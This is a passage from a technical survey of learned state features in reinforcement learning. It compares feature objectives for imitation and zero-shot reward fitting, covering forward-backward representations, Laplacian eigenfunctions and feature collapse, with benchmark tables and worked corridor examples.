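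| Features | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4 tasks) | Walker (4 tasks) | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | 797 | 793 | 834 | 810 |
| Adversarial | 593 | 781 | 750 | 731 |
| Autoencoder | 762 | 639 | 747 | 707 |
| Inverse dynamics | 765 | 155 | 850 | 555 |
| Random | 654 | 605 | 452 | 553 |
| Hilbert | 681 | 210 | 786 | 534 |

If the seeds are independent, the overall averages have standard errors of about 8 to 22 points. The lead of forward dynamics is too large to be due to chance variation between seeds. The difference between adversarial and autoencoder features could be due to chance, as could the order of the last three.

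Much of the ranking depends on the quadruped tasks. On the other six tasks, inverse and forward dynamics both average 822, and Hilbert and autoencoder features are nearly tied at 751 and 752. A single score per objective also hides large differences between tasks. Inverse dynamics scores 936 on Walker Walk but 129 on Quadruped Walk, while random features score 244 on Walker Walk and 914 on Quadruped Stand.

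The choice of features also determines whether Successor Feature Matching beats its competitors. In the main comparison, the three adversarial methods that learn from states alone averaged between 613 and 676. Successor Feature Matching beats all of them with forward dynamics, adversarial or autoencoder features, and loses to all of them with the other three kinds of features. The reported advantage therefore comes from the algorithm together with forward dynamics features, which Jain and colleagues picked after seeing results on the same ten tasks.

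They suspect forward dynamics does best because it uses the structure of the dynamics. They believe inverse dynamics features are hard to learn for the quadruped, and cite earlier work that had the same difficulty. For Hilbert features, they suspect travel times are hard to learn while the data keep changing. Early in training, the replay buffer contains mostly clumsy movements, so two states may seem far apart only because the agent hasn't yet found the quick route between them.

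### The same objectives on fixed data

Some of these explanations can be checked against experiments that kept the data fixed. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, trained features on steps previously collected by exploring agents. The task was not imitation. After training, the program received 10,000 states with their rewards, fitted the reward to the features by linear regression, and followed the policy for the resulting weights. This procedure also relies on the span condition, because the policy optimizes only the part of the reward that the regression captures.

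Four objectives and all ten tasks from the imitation experiment appear again. The table compares the results on the quadruped and the walker. Its fixed-data columns show averages for one of the three datasets, with 10 seeds and 50 features instead of 128.

| Features | Quadruped, imitation | Quadruped, fixed data | Walker, imitation | Walker, fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | 793 | 702 | 834 | 527 |
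| Autoencoder | 639 | 536 | 747 | 422 |
| Inverse dynamics | 155 | 198 | 850 | 511 |
| Random | 605 | 685 | 452 | 258 |

The pattern is nearly the same in both experiments, although their performance levels aren't comparable because the learner had different information in each. Inverse dynamics fails on the quadruped and does well on the walker, and random features do much better on the quadruped than on the walker. Changing data can't be the main reason for either result, since both also occur when the data are fixed.

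Hilbert features do much better when the data are fixed. Park and colleagues compared them with eight other methods, including the four in the table, on the walker, the cheetah, the quadruped and a robot arm. Across four tasks per robot, four datasets and four seeds, Hilbert features had the best overall score, and they were best or nearly best on each robot. This fits the suspicion that changing data caused their poor results in imitation.

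Other explanations are possible, though. The data also changed for the walker, where Hilbert features averaged 786 in imitation. Park and colleagues also gave their program the reward, and they subtracted the average feature vector before using the features. Another difference may be the rescaling to length 1, since the description of the feature network makes no exception for Hilbert features. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so if the Hilbert features were rescaled, they couldn't represent any journey much longer than two steps. With γ = 0.99, discounted travel times can be as long as 100, so this would be a severe restriction, unrelated to the idea of using travel time.

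### Why a kind of feature may do badly

As on Cheetah Run, a low return may come from missing features, the moving target, or the training of the successor features and the policy. Together, the fixed-data results and the comparison of objectives rule out some of these causes.

Random features never change, so a moving target can't explain their low returns. Their return of 244 on Walker Walk must come from a poor span or from difficulties in training on top of them, and the comparison doesn't show which. A random mixture of 24 numbers may well change erratically as the robot moves, which would make its future totals hard to predict.

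Changing features are unlikely to explain the poor result for inverse dynamics on the quadruped, because the data were fixed. Difficulty in learning the features is also a doubtful explanation. Touati and colleagues found that the losses for the various features were all easy to fit and fell smoothly until they converged, and that the hard part was training the successor features and the policies. Random features scored 685 with the same data and algorithm, so neither the data nor the algorithm made the quadruped tasks impossible. It seems more likely that φ fit its loss well but that this was not enough, as in the corridor, where inverse dynamics features reached a loss of zero while treating cells 1 and 4 as the same place.

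What the features contain evidently matters more than how many independent directions they use. Touati and colleagues measured the features' rank as a share of the 50 possible directions. On the quadruped, inverse dynamics used 30% and forward dynamics only 15%, yet forward dynamics had by far the better returns. On the walker, random features used all 50 directions and did worst of the four. The regressions would have shown how well each set of features fitted each reward, but the paper analyzes the features by rank instead.

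The adversarial features show that the inference also fails in the other direction. They came second with an average of 731, although their objective rewards φ for concentrating on a single difference at a time. They probably succeed because φ changes during training, and each new difference it picks out leads the learner to correct another fault in its behaviour. The forward dynamics features also changed during training, so their high returns support the span condition less than the same returns with fixed features would.

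The ranking also might not hold for other rewards. Touati and colleagues tested a maze with four rooms, in which a point had to reach 20 different goals. On the same dataset as in the table, forward dynamics features scored 8, random features 9, and autoencoder and inverse dynamics features 4 each. Features based on eigenvectors of the dynamics scored 707, so the goals were reachable. Touati and colleagues explain that the coordinates x and y already describe where the point is, so the encoders have nothing more to learn. But a weighted sum of x and y is a tilted plane, so it is highest at the edge of the maze rather than at a goal inside it. Forcing φ to use more directions might not help, because φ could keep x and y and fill the remaining features with irrelevant information.

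## Features meant for rewards that are not known in advance

A learner that matches an expert's features never sees the reward, so it can't detect when the reward lies outside their span. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, the agent receives the reward after training and has to express it with the features it already has. Researchers have therefore had to ask which rewards a set of learned features can express. Their answers include the eigenvector features that solved the four-room maze, where autoencoders and dynamics models failed.

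### Fitting a reward after training

The version built on successor features first trains φ with any objective that needs no rewards. It then trains a network to predict the successor features ψ(s, a, z) of a family of policies, one for each weight vector z. The policy π_z picks the action with the highest z·ψ(s, a, z), which is the best action if the reward is z·φ(s). Training samples z at random so that it covers many rewards of this form.

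When the actual reward arrives, as a formula or as a sample of states with their rewards, the program fits it by linear regression:

z = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ]⁻¹ · E[r(s)φ(s)]

The averages are over recorded states, and the first factor corrects for correlations between the features. The program then follows π_z without further training. If the reward is w·φ(s) in every state, the regression returns w, and π_z is optimal provided training was perfect. For any other reward, the program optimizes only the part that the regression fits.

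Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues call this dependence on the choice of features "the curse of φ" in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their bound on the loss multiplies the largest misfit by a constant that depends on γ, much as Syed and Schapire's bound does for imitation.

A zero-shot agent needs one good policy for the fitted reward, but the guarantee for imitation has to hold for every policy that matches the expert's feature totals. The same features can therefore be good enough for one purpose but not the other.

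### Laplacian eigenfunctions

One way to choose features without a reward is to look for functions that change slowly as an agent explores. The loss is

E‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² + penalty

where s′ is the state that follows s in the data. The penalty keeps the features uncorrelated and their average squares near 1. Without it, φ could bring the loss to zero by giving every state the same features. The functions that minimize this loss are eigenfunctions of the Laplacian, an operator that compares a function's value in a state with its average value one step away. (An eigenfunction is an eigenvector viewed as a function of the state.)

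Suppose the exploring agent moves left or right at random in the corridor and turns back at the ends. In the long run, it spends an eighth of its time in each end cell and a quarter in each of the other three. This random walk has four eigenfunctions besides the constant. One step multiplies each of them by a number λ, and those with a larger λ change more slowly. The table gives the share of a reward's variance that each eigenfunction explains, with cells weighted by how often the agent visits them.

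| Eigenfunction | λ | Original reward (−1 to 1) | Minus the distance from the centre | Reward only in cell 4 | Reward only in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1) | 0.71 | 97% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| (1, 0, −1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| (1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1) | −0.71 | 3% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| (1, −1, 1, −1, 1) | −1 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |

A single slow feature almost captures the corridor's original reward, which rises steadily from left to right. It captures only a third of a reward placed in cell 4 alone, because a slow function can't single out one cell. The feature x alone can't express −|x| at all. Adding the next eigenfunction puts −|x| exactly in the span but doesn't capture any more of the reward in cell 4.

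The difference between 97% and 33% matters for imitation. Suppose the slowest eigenfunction is the only feature, and the expert shuttles between cells 3 and 4. A learner can match the expert's feature total by shuttling between cells 4 and 5 in 61% of its runs and between cells 3 and 2 in the rest. Under the original reward, the expert's and learner's returns differ by 0.76, which is the largest gap possible between two matching policies and about 6% of the range from worst to best. Under the reward in cell 4, the expert is optimal and earns 4.74, while the learner earns only 2.90.

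A zero-shot agent with the same feature would do perfectly on the reward in cell 4. The regression, with a constant added, gives fitted rewards of (−0.10, 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.60). The best policy for these is to go right and shuttle between cells 4 and 5, so the agent visits cell 4 as often as the corridor's rules allow. This is partly luck. If the agent could also stay where it is, it would walk through cell 4 and settle in cell 5, where the fitted reward is highest, and its return would be 0.9 instead of 9. (An explorer that stays put half the time and otherwise walks at random has the same eigenfunctions, so the fit would not change.)

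Touati and colleagues give an example in which a poor fit is harmless. On a ring of n cells, the slowest eigenfunctions are a sine and a cosine. When n is 100, these two features explain only 2% of the variance of a reward placed in a single cell. But the fitted reward peaks in exactly that cell and falls off smoothly on both sides, so its best policy takes the shorter way there. Two features are therefore enough to reach any of the 100 cells. They fail for a reward placed in two opposite cells, because the fits for the two cells cancel and the regression returns zero.

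The share of variance explained is therefore a rough guide. It is high when the features nearly contain the reward, but you can't tell from a low share whether the agent will fail, because that depends on where the fitted reward peaks and what the agent can do there.

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, take a different route, which does not begin with a choice of φ. They learn how much discounted time a policy will spend in each future state, and write this as a product of two short lists of numbers. The forward list F(s, a, z) describes the future of a state and action under the policy π_z. The backward list B(s⁺) describes how an agent gets to the state s⁺. The two should satisfy

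discounted time in s⁺, starting from s and a ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺)·ρ(s⁺)

where ρ(s⁺) is the share of the data that s⁺ makes up. To get the action value for a reward r, one multiplies the time in each state by the reward there and sums:

Σ r(s⁺) · F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) · ρ(s⁺) = F(s, a, z)·z_r, where z_r = E[r(s⁺)B(s⁺)]

The list z_r, which is an average over recorded states, contains all the information about the reward r. Touati and Ollivier define π_z as the policy that picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. When z = z_r, this quantity is the policy's own action value under r. A policy that always picks the best action according to its own values is optimal, so π_z with z = z_r is optimal for r.

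Training uses the recursion that the discounted times obey. The program draws a random z, a recorded step from s to s′, and an unrelated state s⁺ from the data. In the version that Touati and colleagues later tested, which counts visits from the next state on, the loss is

E[(F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺) − γ·F̄(s′, a′, z)·B̄(s⁺))²] − 2·E[F(s, a, z)·B(s′)]

where a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′ and the bars mark older copies of the networks. The first term makes the predicted time in s⁺ consistent from one step to the next. The second raises the prediction for the state the agent actually reached. Setting F and B to zero everywhere does not minimize this loss, because an agent always spends time somewhere.

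### Do they cover any reward?

Touati and Ollivier prove that if F and B are exact, the resulting policy is optimal for any bounded reward, which seems to remove the span condition in that case. However, F and B have a fixed number of entries d, and Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that exactness requires d to be at least the number of state-action pairs. That number is 8 in the corridor and infinite for a robot with continuous states.

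With a smaller d, some rewards are uncorrelated with every entry of B. For these rewards z_r is zero, and the program handles them as if they were zero everywhere, a limitation that Touati and Ollivier acknowledge. Touati and colleagues write that, for finite d, the policies are guaranteed to be optimal only for rewards in the span of B. The claim to cover any reward therefore holds only in an ideal case that no continuous problem can reach.

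In the corridor, suppose d = 2 and F and B describe only the random walk instead of a family of policies. The best approximation of the discounted times then uses the constant and the slowest eigenfunction. A reward in the middle cell is uncorrelated with that eigenfunction, so z_r retains only the reward's average, and every action looks equally good. Actual forward-backward training averages over many policies, which changes B, but two numbers are still too few to encode the positions of five independent rewards.

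Zheng and colleagues add that whenever d is too small, the error in the predicted action values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. Scaling up a reward that is uncorrelated with B increases the error by the same factor, but if rewards have a fixed scale, the error has a limit. Wrong values also don't always lead to wrong actions. The corridor's fastest eigenfunction, (1, −1, 1, −1, 1), depends only on whether the step is odd or even, so no policy can influence its total, and B can omit it without affecting the choice of actions.

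Di Ventura and colleagues measured this trade-off in a grid of four rooms with 104 states, small enough to calculate every error exactly. For successor features, they used indicators of blocks of cells as φ. As the blocks became finer, the reward misfit went to zero, but it became harder to learn successor features that worked across many tasks. Forward-backward features had no separate reward misfit, since the method never assumes that the reward is a weighted sum, but they had a large error from the imperfect product F·B, which fell as d grew. The two methods had similar total errors. With forward-backward features, a reward that B leaves out thus counts as an error in predicting visits rather than as a reward misfit, but it still hurts the agent's performance.

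Forward-backward features have a practical advantage, because a single objective trains both lists and a designer can raise d without inventing new features. Touati and Ollivier found that about 100 entries were enough for navigation tasks. The agent's long-range behaviour was right, but the rewards became blurred locally. A designer who knows which part of the state matters can also restrict B's input to that part, as Armengol Urpí and colleagues did with their hand-picked quantities.

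### Eleven methods on the same data

Touati and colleagues ran the comparison that made these two kinds of features the standard choices. They tested eleven methods: forward-backward representations, the four objectives discussed earlier, and successor features with Laplacian eigenfunctions, contrastive learning, a diversity objective, latent prediction and two other factorizations of the dynamics. The 13 tasks were reaching goals in the maze and four tasks each for the walker, the cheetah and the quadruped. Each method trained on data collected by three exploring agents, to separate the quality of the features from the quality of exploration.

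The baseline was TD3 trained on the same data with the task rewards included. Averaged over all environments and datasets, forward-backward representations reached 81% of TD3's performance and Laplacian eigenfunctions reached 74%. They were the only two methods that did well on all of them. On the best dataset for each, they reached 85% and 78%.

The average weights the four environments equally, so a kind of feature that failed in the maze lost about a quarter of its possible score. Forward and inverse dynamics features performed well on the walker and the cheetah. The overall ranking therefore depends on how much importance one gives to reaching arbitrary places, which Laplacian features are particularly suited to.

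Touati and colleagues offer a reason why long-term predictions make better features than one-step predictions. A robot hardly moves in one time step, so the eigenvalues of the one-step transition matrix are all close to 1, which makes it hard to choose the few that matter. Summing over future steps spreads the eigenvalues out. With γ = 0.98, the values λ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 differ by only 4%, but the corresponding long-run totals, 1/(1 − γλ), are 33.6 and 14.5.

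These early results all came from small, deterministic environments. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) describes earlier forward-backward methods as effective only on toy problems and fairly simple movement tasks. That paper replaces the linear encoding of the reward with a non-linear one. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) moves to a simulated human body and reports performance competitive with methods trained for each task. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) returns to latent prediction, in which φ learns to predict its own next value.

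Zheng and colleagues simplified the method. In ordinary forward-backward training, the policies depend on F, and F has to describe the policies, so each keeps changing the other's target. Their one-step version describes only the policy that collected the data. Given a reward, it picks the action with the highest value under that policy, which is a single round of improvement. They report 24% better zero-shot performance on average over ten domains. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that one round of improvement is not guaranteed to reach the optimum, even with perfect training. The better results in practice suggest that training errors in the original method outweighed the benefit of its theoretical guarantee.

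Forward-backward methods can fail because of gaps in their data, even when their features span the reward. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that these methods overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, especially when the dataset is small or poor. When he removed every leftward step from a maze dataset, the agent reached neither of two goals, while a version that penalised unfamiliar actions reached both.

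### The best features for random rewards

Touati and colleagues noted that nobody had a precise theory connecting features to later performance. In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier provides one for rewards drawn at random. He considers three families:

- Every state-action pair gets an independent random reward, with more variation where the data are thin.
- A single state-action pair, drawn from the data, carries the whole reward, as when an agent has to reach a goal.
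- A random number of pairs carry rewards of random size and sign.

The agent also receives a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. The penalty is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When T is large, the best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities shifted slightly towards actions with higher values. The agent then needs only the successor features of the reference policy.

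The theorem depends on the advantage of an action, meaning how much better its value is than the average value in that state. Write A for the true advantages under the reference policy and Â for the ones the agent calculates from the fitted reward. Ollivier proves that the agent's gain over the reference policy is

(E[A²] − E[(Â − A)²]) / (2T(1−γ))

up to an error of order 1/T². Averaging this over random rewards gives a score for each feature. One treats the feature as if it were the reward and calculates the average squared advantage it would produce, relative to the feature's own average square. The best d features are those with the highest scores, subject to being uncorrelated. The answer is the same for all three families, although one has rewards everywhere and another has a reward in just one place.

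In the corridor, one can calculate these scores by hand if the features depend only on the state. For an eigenfunction with multiplier λ, the score is

γ²(1 − λ²) / (1 − γλ)²

With γ = 0.9, the four eigenfunctions in the table score 3.06, 0.81, 0.15 and 0. The last one scores zero because no policy can change its total. Shaping terms in general also score zero, since they give every action the same value as the average action, so Ollivier's criterion uses no features to represent them.

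This ranking agrees with the Laplacian's only because the corridor is short. The score is highest when λ is close to γ, so the slowest functions rank lower in a longer corridor. In a corridor of 21 cells, still with γ = 0.9, the slowest non-constant eigenfunction drops to seventh. It changes so little between neighbouring cells that an agent looking about ten steps ahead gains little from following it. The practical difference is small, however, because with five features the Laplacian's choice has a total score within 5% of the best.

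For robots, the eigenfunctions themselves differ too. In a deterministic world with γ close to 1, Ollivier's features are the leading eigenfunctions of Δ⁻¹ + (Δ⁻¹)\*, where Δ is the Laplacian operator and the star marks the time-reversed operator. Laplacian features are the eigenfunctions of Δ + Δ\* with the smallest eigenvalues. Inverting before or after symmetrising gives the same features if the reference policy's movements are reversible, meaning that every step is equally common in both directions. This holds for the random walk in the corridor but not for a robot whose state includes its velocity, since the robot would have to flip its velocity in a single step to go back. Ollivier thinks that Laplacian and forward-backward features may have done well in the comparison because they came closest to the optimal features.

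The same paper shows that feature maps of the same size cannot be ranked by how small they make the Bellman gap on average over random rewards. The Bellman gap measures how far estimated action values violate the recursion that true values obey. Successor features give the exact values for the fitted reward, so the gap in each state is the difference between the fitted reward and the true one. Averaged over random rewards, the squared gap is the number of state-action pairs minus the number of features, whichever independent features one picks. For the same reason, any 128 features explain on average 12.8% of a random reward over 1,000 states. In the corridor, the slowest and the fastest eigenfunctions would each leave an average squared gap of 8 − 1 = 7, even though one is the most useful of the four and the other is useless. A regression can therefore rank feature maps of the same size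 only on rewards that someone cares about.

Ollivier acknowledges that the paper gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features. The results hold up to an error of order 1/T², while the gains are of order 1/T, so the ranking is reliable only when the penalty keeps the agent close to the reference policy. However, the zero-shot agents in the experiments took the best action outright. The encoding of the reward is still linear, and the dynamics must stay the same.

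The theorem's features are optimal on average over rewards without any structure, whereas an expert to be imitated has one particular reward. In the five-cell corridor, the slowest eigenfunction is the best single state feature on average, yet it explains none of a reward in the middle cell. The optimal features are a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the expert, but they do not guarantee that the expert's reward is in their span.

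### Imitation with features trained in advance

In *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) use forward-backward representations for imitation. They train F, B and the policies π_z once for each environment, on data from an exploring agent, without rewards or demonstrations. When a demonstration arrives, the learner keeps all the networks fixed and only looks for a suitable z.

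One of their methods is feature matching in the sense of Abbeel and Ng. F gives the successor features of B after a rescaling by the matrix C = E[B(s)B(s)ᵀ], so C·F(s, z) predicts the totals of B for the policy π_z. The demonstration supplies the expert's totals. The learner adjusts z by gradient descent to reduce

E‖C·F(s_t, z) − (B(s_t+1) + γ·B(s_t+2) + γ²·B(s_t+3) + …)‖²

where the average runs over the states s_t of the demonstration. Like the workshop version of Successor Feature Matching, this compares the totals from every state in the demonstration, and not only from the start.

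The learner can choose only among the policies π_z, each of which is approximately optimal for some reward in the span of B. Pirotta and colleagues acknowledge that this discards any information outside the features. They also considered matching the expert's whole distribution over states, but the resulting loss was nearly the same because F and B do not capture whatever B leaves out.

The experiments covered 21 tasks across the maze, cheetah, quadruped and walker environments. Each task had one demonstration from an expert trained with TD3 on the true reward. The table gives the learner's return as a percentage of the expert's for several ways of finding z and for TD3-IL, a conventional method that trains from scratch on each demonstration.

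| Method | Cheetah | Maze | Quadruped | Walker | All 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 49 | 39 | 57 | 66 | 51 |
| Feature matching through Bellman gaps | 56 | 49 | 71 | 70 | 59 |
| Behavioural cloning among the π_z | 44 | 77 | 76 | 67 | 68 |
| Reward on the expert's states | 61 | 70 | 77 | 66 | 69 |
| Following the expert goal by goal | 61 | 89 | 79 | 68 | 77 |
| TD3-IL (trained from scratch) | 66 | 65 | 81 | 73 | 70 |

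With the pretrained model, placing a reward on the states that the expert visited takes less than five seconds, because z is then just the average of B over the demonstration. TD3-IL takes about seven hours and scores only one point more.

Direct feature matching came last among the methods that use the pretrained model, but a poor span is unlikely to be the main reason. The method that rewards the expert's states uses the same B and the same policies, and it averaged 69% of the expert's return. Feature matching started from the z that this method had found and used gradient descent to try to bring the totals closer to the expert's, but the resulting policies averaged 51%.

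If F were exact and B contained the reward, a very close match would have guaranteed a return near the expert's. So at least one of three things must have gone wrong: the search stopped far from a match, F predicted the wrong totals for the policies it led to, or B lacked part of the reward. The scores don't show which. Errors in F are a plausible cause, since a search that minimizes predicted mismatch tends to find policies whose mismatch F underestimates. Pirotta and colleagues warn that, because the pretrained model is imperfect, even unlimited demonstrations may not be enough to recover the expert's performance.

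The best method doesn't need a single weight vector. At every step it takes the state ten steps ahead in the demonstration as its goal and sets z to the value of B there, much as Hilbert representations reach goals. It also works when no fixed reward would produce the expert's behavior, as Pirotta and colleagues showed by having the walker imitate sequences of yoga poses. But the learner can only retrace one recorded path and has no policy to follow once the recording ends. The method's slight lead also disappeared when the learner started from different states than the expert.

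Imitation with a pretrained model also depends on the dynamics staying the same as in training. *When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) examines what happens when they change. In the corridor, just allowing the agent to stay in place made x² an unsafe feature for the reward −|x|. Slow eigenfunctions learned from an agent that always moves could become unsafe in the same way.

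## How learned features lose rewards they should express

Training can reduce the set of rewards that a feature map can express. One example is latent prediction, in which φ learns to predict its own next value. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues found that this objective makes the features of different states more similar, so they can express fewer rewards. The paper adds a term to the loss to prevent this problem, called feature collapse.

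### A loss that a constant feature solves

The loss for latent prediction is that of a forward dynamics model, with the next state's features in place of the next state:

E‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

This way, the network doesn't have to reconstruct every detail of the state. The loss also uses only recorded actions, whereas forward-backward training has to estimate what follows actions its own policies would pick. But if φ gives every state the same features, f can predict them perfectly, so the loss is zero even though the span contains only constant rewards.

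Shrinking the features also lowers the loss. Suppose the agent moves at random in the corridor and the only feature is k·u, where u = (1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1) is the slowest eigenfunction and k is a scale that training can change. For simplicity, suppose the predictor ignores the action and multiplies the current feature by a number m. The best m is 0.71, which gives a loss of 0.25·k². Lowering k from 1 to 0.1 divides the loss by 100, but the predictions are no better relative to the size of the feature.

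The usual remedy is to stop the gradient, which means treating φ(s′) as a fixed target when adjusting φ. The target often comes from an older copy of φ that changes slowly. In the example, only the k in the prediction can then respond to the loss, and the derivative with respect to it is

k·m·(m − 0.71)

The derivative is zero when m = 0.71, so gradient descent doesn't change the feature's scale if the predictor is perfect. If m differs from 0.71 by a random amount n that averages zero, the derivative averages k·E[n²]. This is positive, so gradient descent shrinks the feature again.

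*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that linear features can't collapse if training stops the gradient and always uses the best predictor. In its experiments, features that started out orthogonal began to align when either condition failed. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) also gives a proof for linear models and reports that stopping the gradient kept the similarity between features several orders of magnitude lower. Neither proof covers a nonlinear network with an imperfect predictor.

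Jajoo and colleagues trained such a network with a slowly changing target, on data from an exploring agent. The features did not become constant, but the average cosine similarity between the features of different states rose during training, which the researchers call a mild form of collapse. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way.

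### Large weights before the span shrinks

Even a mild collapse can make a reward impossible to express in practice, because nearly parallel features, such as x and x + 0.01·|x|, need large weights. Suppose the corridor's two features are now 1 and 1 + c·x, and the reward is the original x/2. For any c above zero, the reward lies in the span, because it equals the second feature minus the first, divided by 2c. As c falls, the cells' feature values become more alike, the two features become nearly parallel, and the required weights of ±1/(2c) grow.

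| c | Cosine similarity of cells 1 and 5 | Length of the weight vector | Distance between feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.71 | 26.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 7.1 | 2.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.9998 | 71 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | no weights work | 0 |

The last column compares the expert, which shuttles between cells 4 and 5, with its mirror image. Their returns differ by 13.26 in every row. At c = 0.01, the weights are −50 and 50, so an error of 0.1 in each feature total can change the estimated return by 10. A neural network that estimates successor features will easily make errors of this size.

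### The orthogonality penalty

The penalty concerns the matrix Σ = E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ], which contains the average product of every pair of features. Jajoo and colleagues add

β·‖Σ − I‖²

to the prediction loss, where I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ − I‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the difference, and β sets the strength. The penalty is zero when different features are uncorrelated, in the sense that their products average zero, and each feature's square averages 1. In the example with c = 0.01 and equally common cells, ‖Σ − I‖² is about 2. Replacing the second feature with x/√2 brings it to zero, and the reward then needs a weight of only 0.71.

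They also rescale every state's feature vector to length √d, so φ can't shrink to zero. If all states then had the same features, the penalty ‖Σ − I‖² would be d(d − 1), or 261,632 for 512 features. Laplacian features and the usual implementation of forward-backward features rely on similar penalties.

A penalty of zero also means that the average cosine similarity between two randomly drawn states is at most 1/d, but a low average similarity does not imply a penalty of zero. If half the states have the feature vector v and the other half have −v, the average similarity is zero, yet every feature is a multiple of the same function. The similarity curves in the paper are therefore only indirect evidence about the span. Even a penalty of zero does not determine which d functions φ uses. In the corridor, for example, x/√2 as the only feature has a penalty of zero but can't express −|x|.

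### What a small loss guarantees

The penalty keeps the weights short. Let η = ‖Σ − I‖, and suppose it is below 1. For any weight vector w, the average squared reward is

E[(w·φ(s))²] = wᵀΣw ≥ (1 − η)·‖w‖²

A reward in the span with root-mean-square size R therefore has a weight vector of length at most R/√(1 − η). This bound limits how much error in the predicted reward can result from an error in predicting the next features.

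Jajoo and colleagues use this to bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. Let L be the total loss for predictions one step ahead, including the penalty, and let R now be the largest possible reward. Let D measure how differently the two policies spread their time over state-action pairs, relative to the data. If L is below β and the learned policy always takes the action it estimates to be best, the shortfall is at most

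D·R/(1−γ)² · √( L / (1 − √(L/β)) )

The proof assumes the span condition, so a small loss is no evidence that the condition holds. The proof also requires the estimated action values to be weighted sums of φ. The programs in the experiments instead learn successor features with a second network, so the proof doesn't apply to them. D must also be finite, so the data must cover every state-action pair that either policy visits.

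The bound is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, β = 1, D = 1 and R = 1, the loss has to fall below about 0.0001 before the bound drops under 100, the largest possible return. The squares of 512 features sum to 512 in every state, so the squared error has to be less than about one five-millionth of that sum.

### Results with plentiful data

In the experiments, φ trains first and then stays fixed while the successor features and policies train, so changes in φ do not shift their training targets. The first comparison used data from an exploring agent and 16 tasks, four of which require moving a point to a corner. The competing methods include proto successor measures, which train features to predict the discounted visits of a fixed collection of policies. The table gives mean returns over four seeds.

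| Features | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Point | All 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction with penalty | 621 | 610 | 613 | 671 | 629 |
| Proto successor measures | 689 | 626 | 619 | 514 | 612 |
| Forward-backward | 595 | 586 | 569 | 427 | 544 |
| Laplacian | 137 | 317 | 601 | 501 | 389 |
| Hilbert | 348 | 194 | 290 | 308 | 285 |

Latent prediction leads proto successor measures only because of the point tasks, as it is slightly behind on all three robots. The comparison also slightly favours latent prediction, because Jajoo and colleagues chose its number of features by the returns on these same tasks but used previously published sizes for the other methods. When every method had 512 features, the averages were 586 for latent prediction, 580 for proto successor measures, 576 for forward-backward and 170 for random features. A simple objective with a penalty can therefore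 perform about as well as much more complicated ones. Hilbert features came last here but had the best overall score in Park and colleagues' own comparison, so any single ranking is limited evidence of which method is best.

The second comparison used 45 tasks for a simulated human body whose state has 358 numbers. Among the methods with fixed features, latent prediction had an average return of 91, forward-backward 88, Hilbert 84 and proto successor measures 79. A reference method that kept training its features while the agent practised averaged 152. Latent prediction beat the reference on several tasks that involve raising the arms, but scored 5 on crouching, where the reference scored 226. The returns aren't enough to determine whether the fixed features did worse overall because they couldn't express some rewards.

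To test the penalty, Jajoo and colleagues varied β on the first set of tasks. Without the penalty, similarity rose in all four environments. With β = 0.01, similarity fell steeply and returns rose by a statistically significant amount, and β = 1 gave the best returns. Different objectives need penalties of different strengths. *TD-JEPA* (2025) found that contrastive methods did best with a very strong orthogonality penalty, while a weaker one was enough for latent prediction in some environments.

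Without rescaling the predicted features, the average return also fell, from 586 to 519. Varying the prediction horizon among 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps made little difference.

### Results with narrow data

Another comparison used recordings of three robots controlled by half-trained agents, in some cases mixed with recordings of experts. Each method was run with ten seeds on six datasets and scored on a scale where an expert gets about 100. Latent prediction averaged 74, Hilbert features 64, forward-backward features 49 and proto successor measures 46. The paper claims that latent prediction significantly outperforms forward-backward features on all six datasets. The difference can't be significant on one of the hopper datasets, where the means are 44.9 and 43.8 and the standard deviations are 13 and 7.

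The paper also separates the effects of the prediction loss and the penalty on the three datasets that include experts:

| Loss used to train φ | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 51 | 56 | 95 | 68 |
| Latent prediction only | 49 | 55 | 98 | 67 |
| Latent prediction and penalty | 89 | 76 | 101 | 88 |
| Forward-backward loss only | 64 | 59 | 89 | 71 |
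| Forward-backward loss and penalty | 55 | 50 | 37 | 47 |
| All three | 89 | 49 | 27 | 55 |

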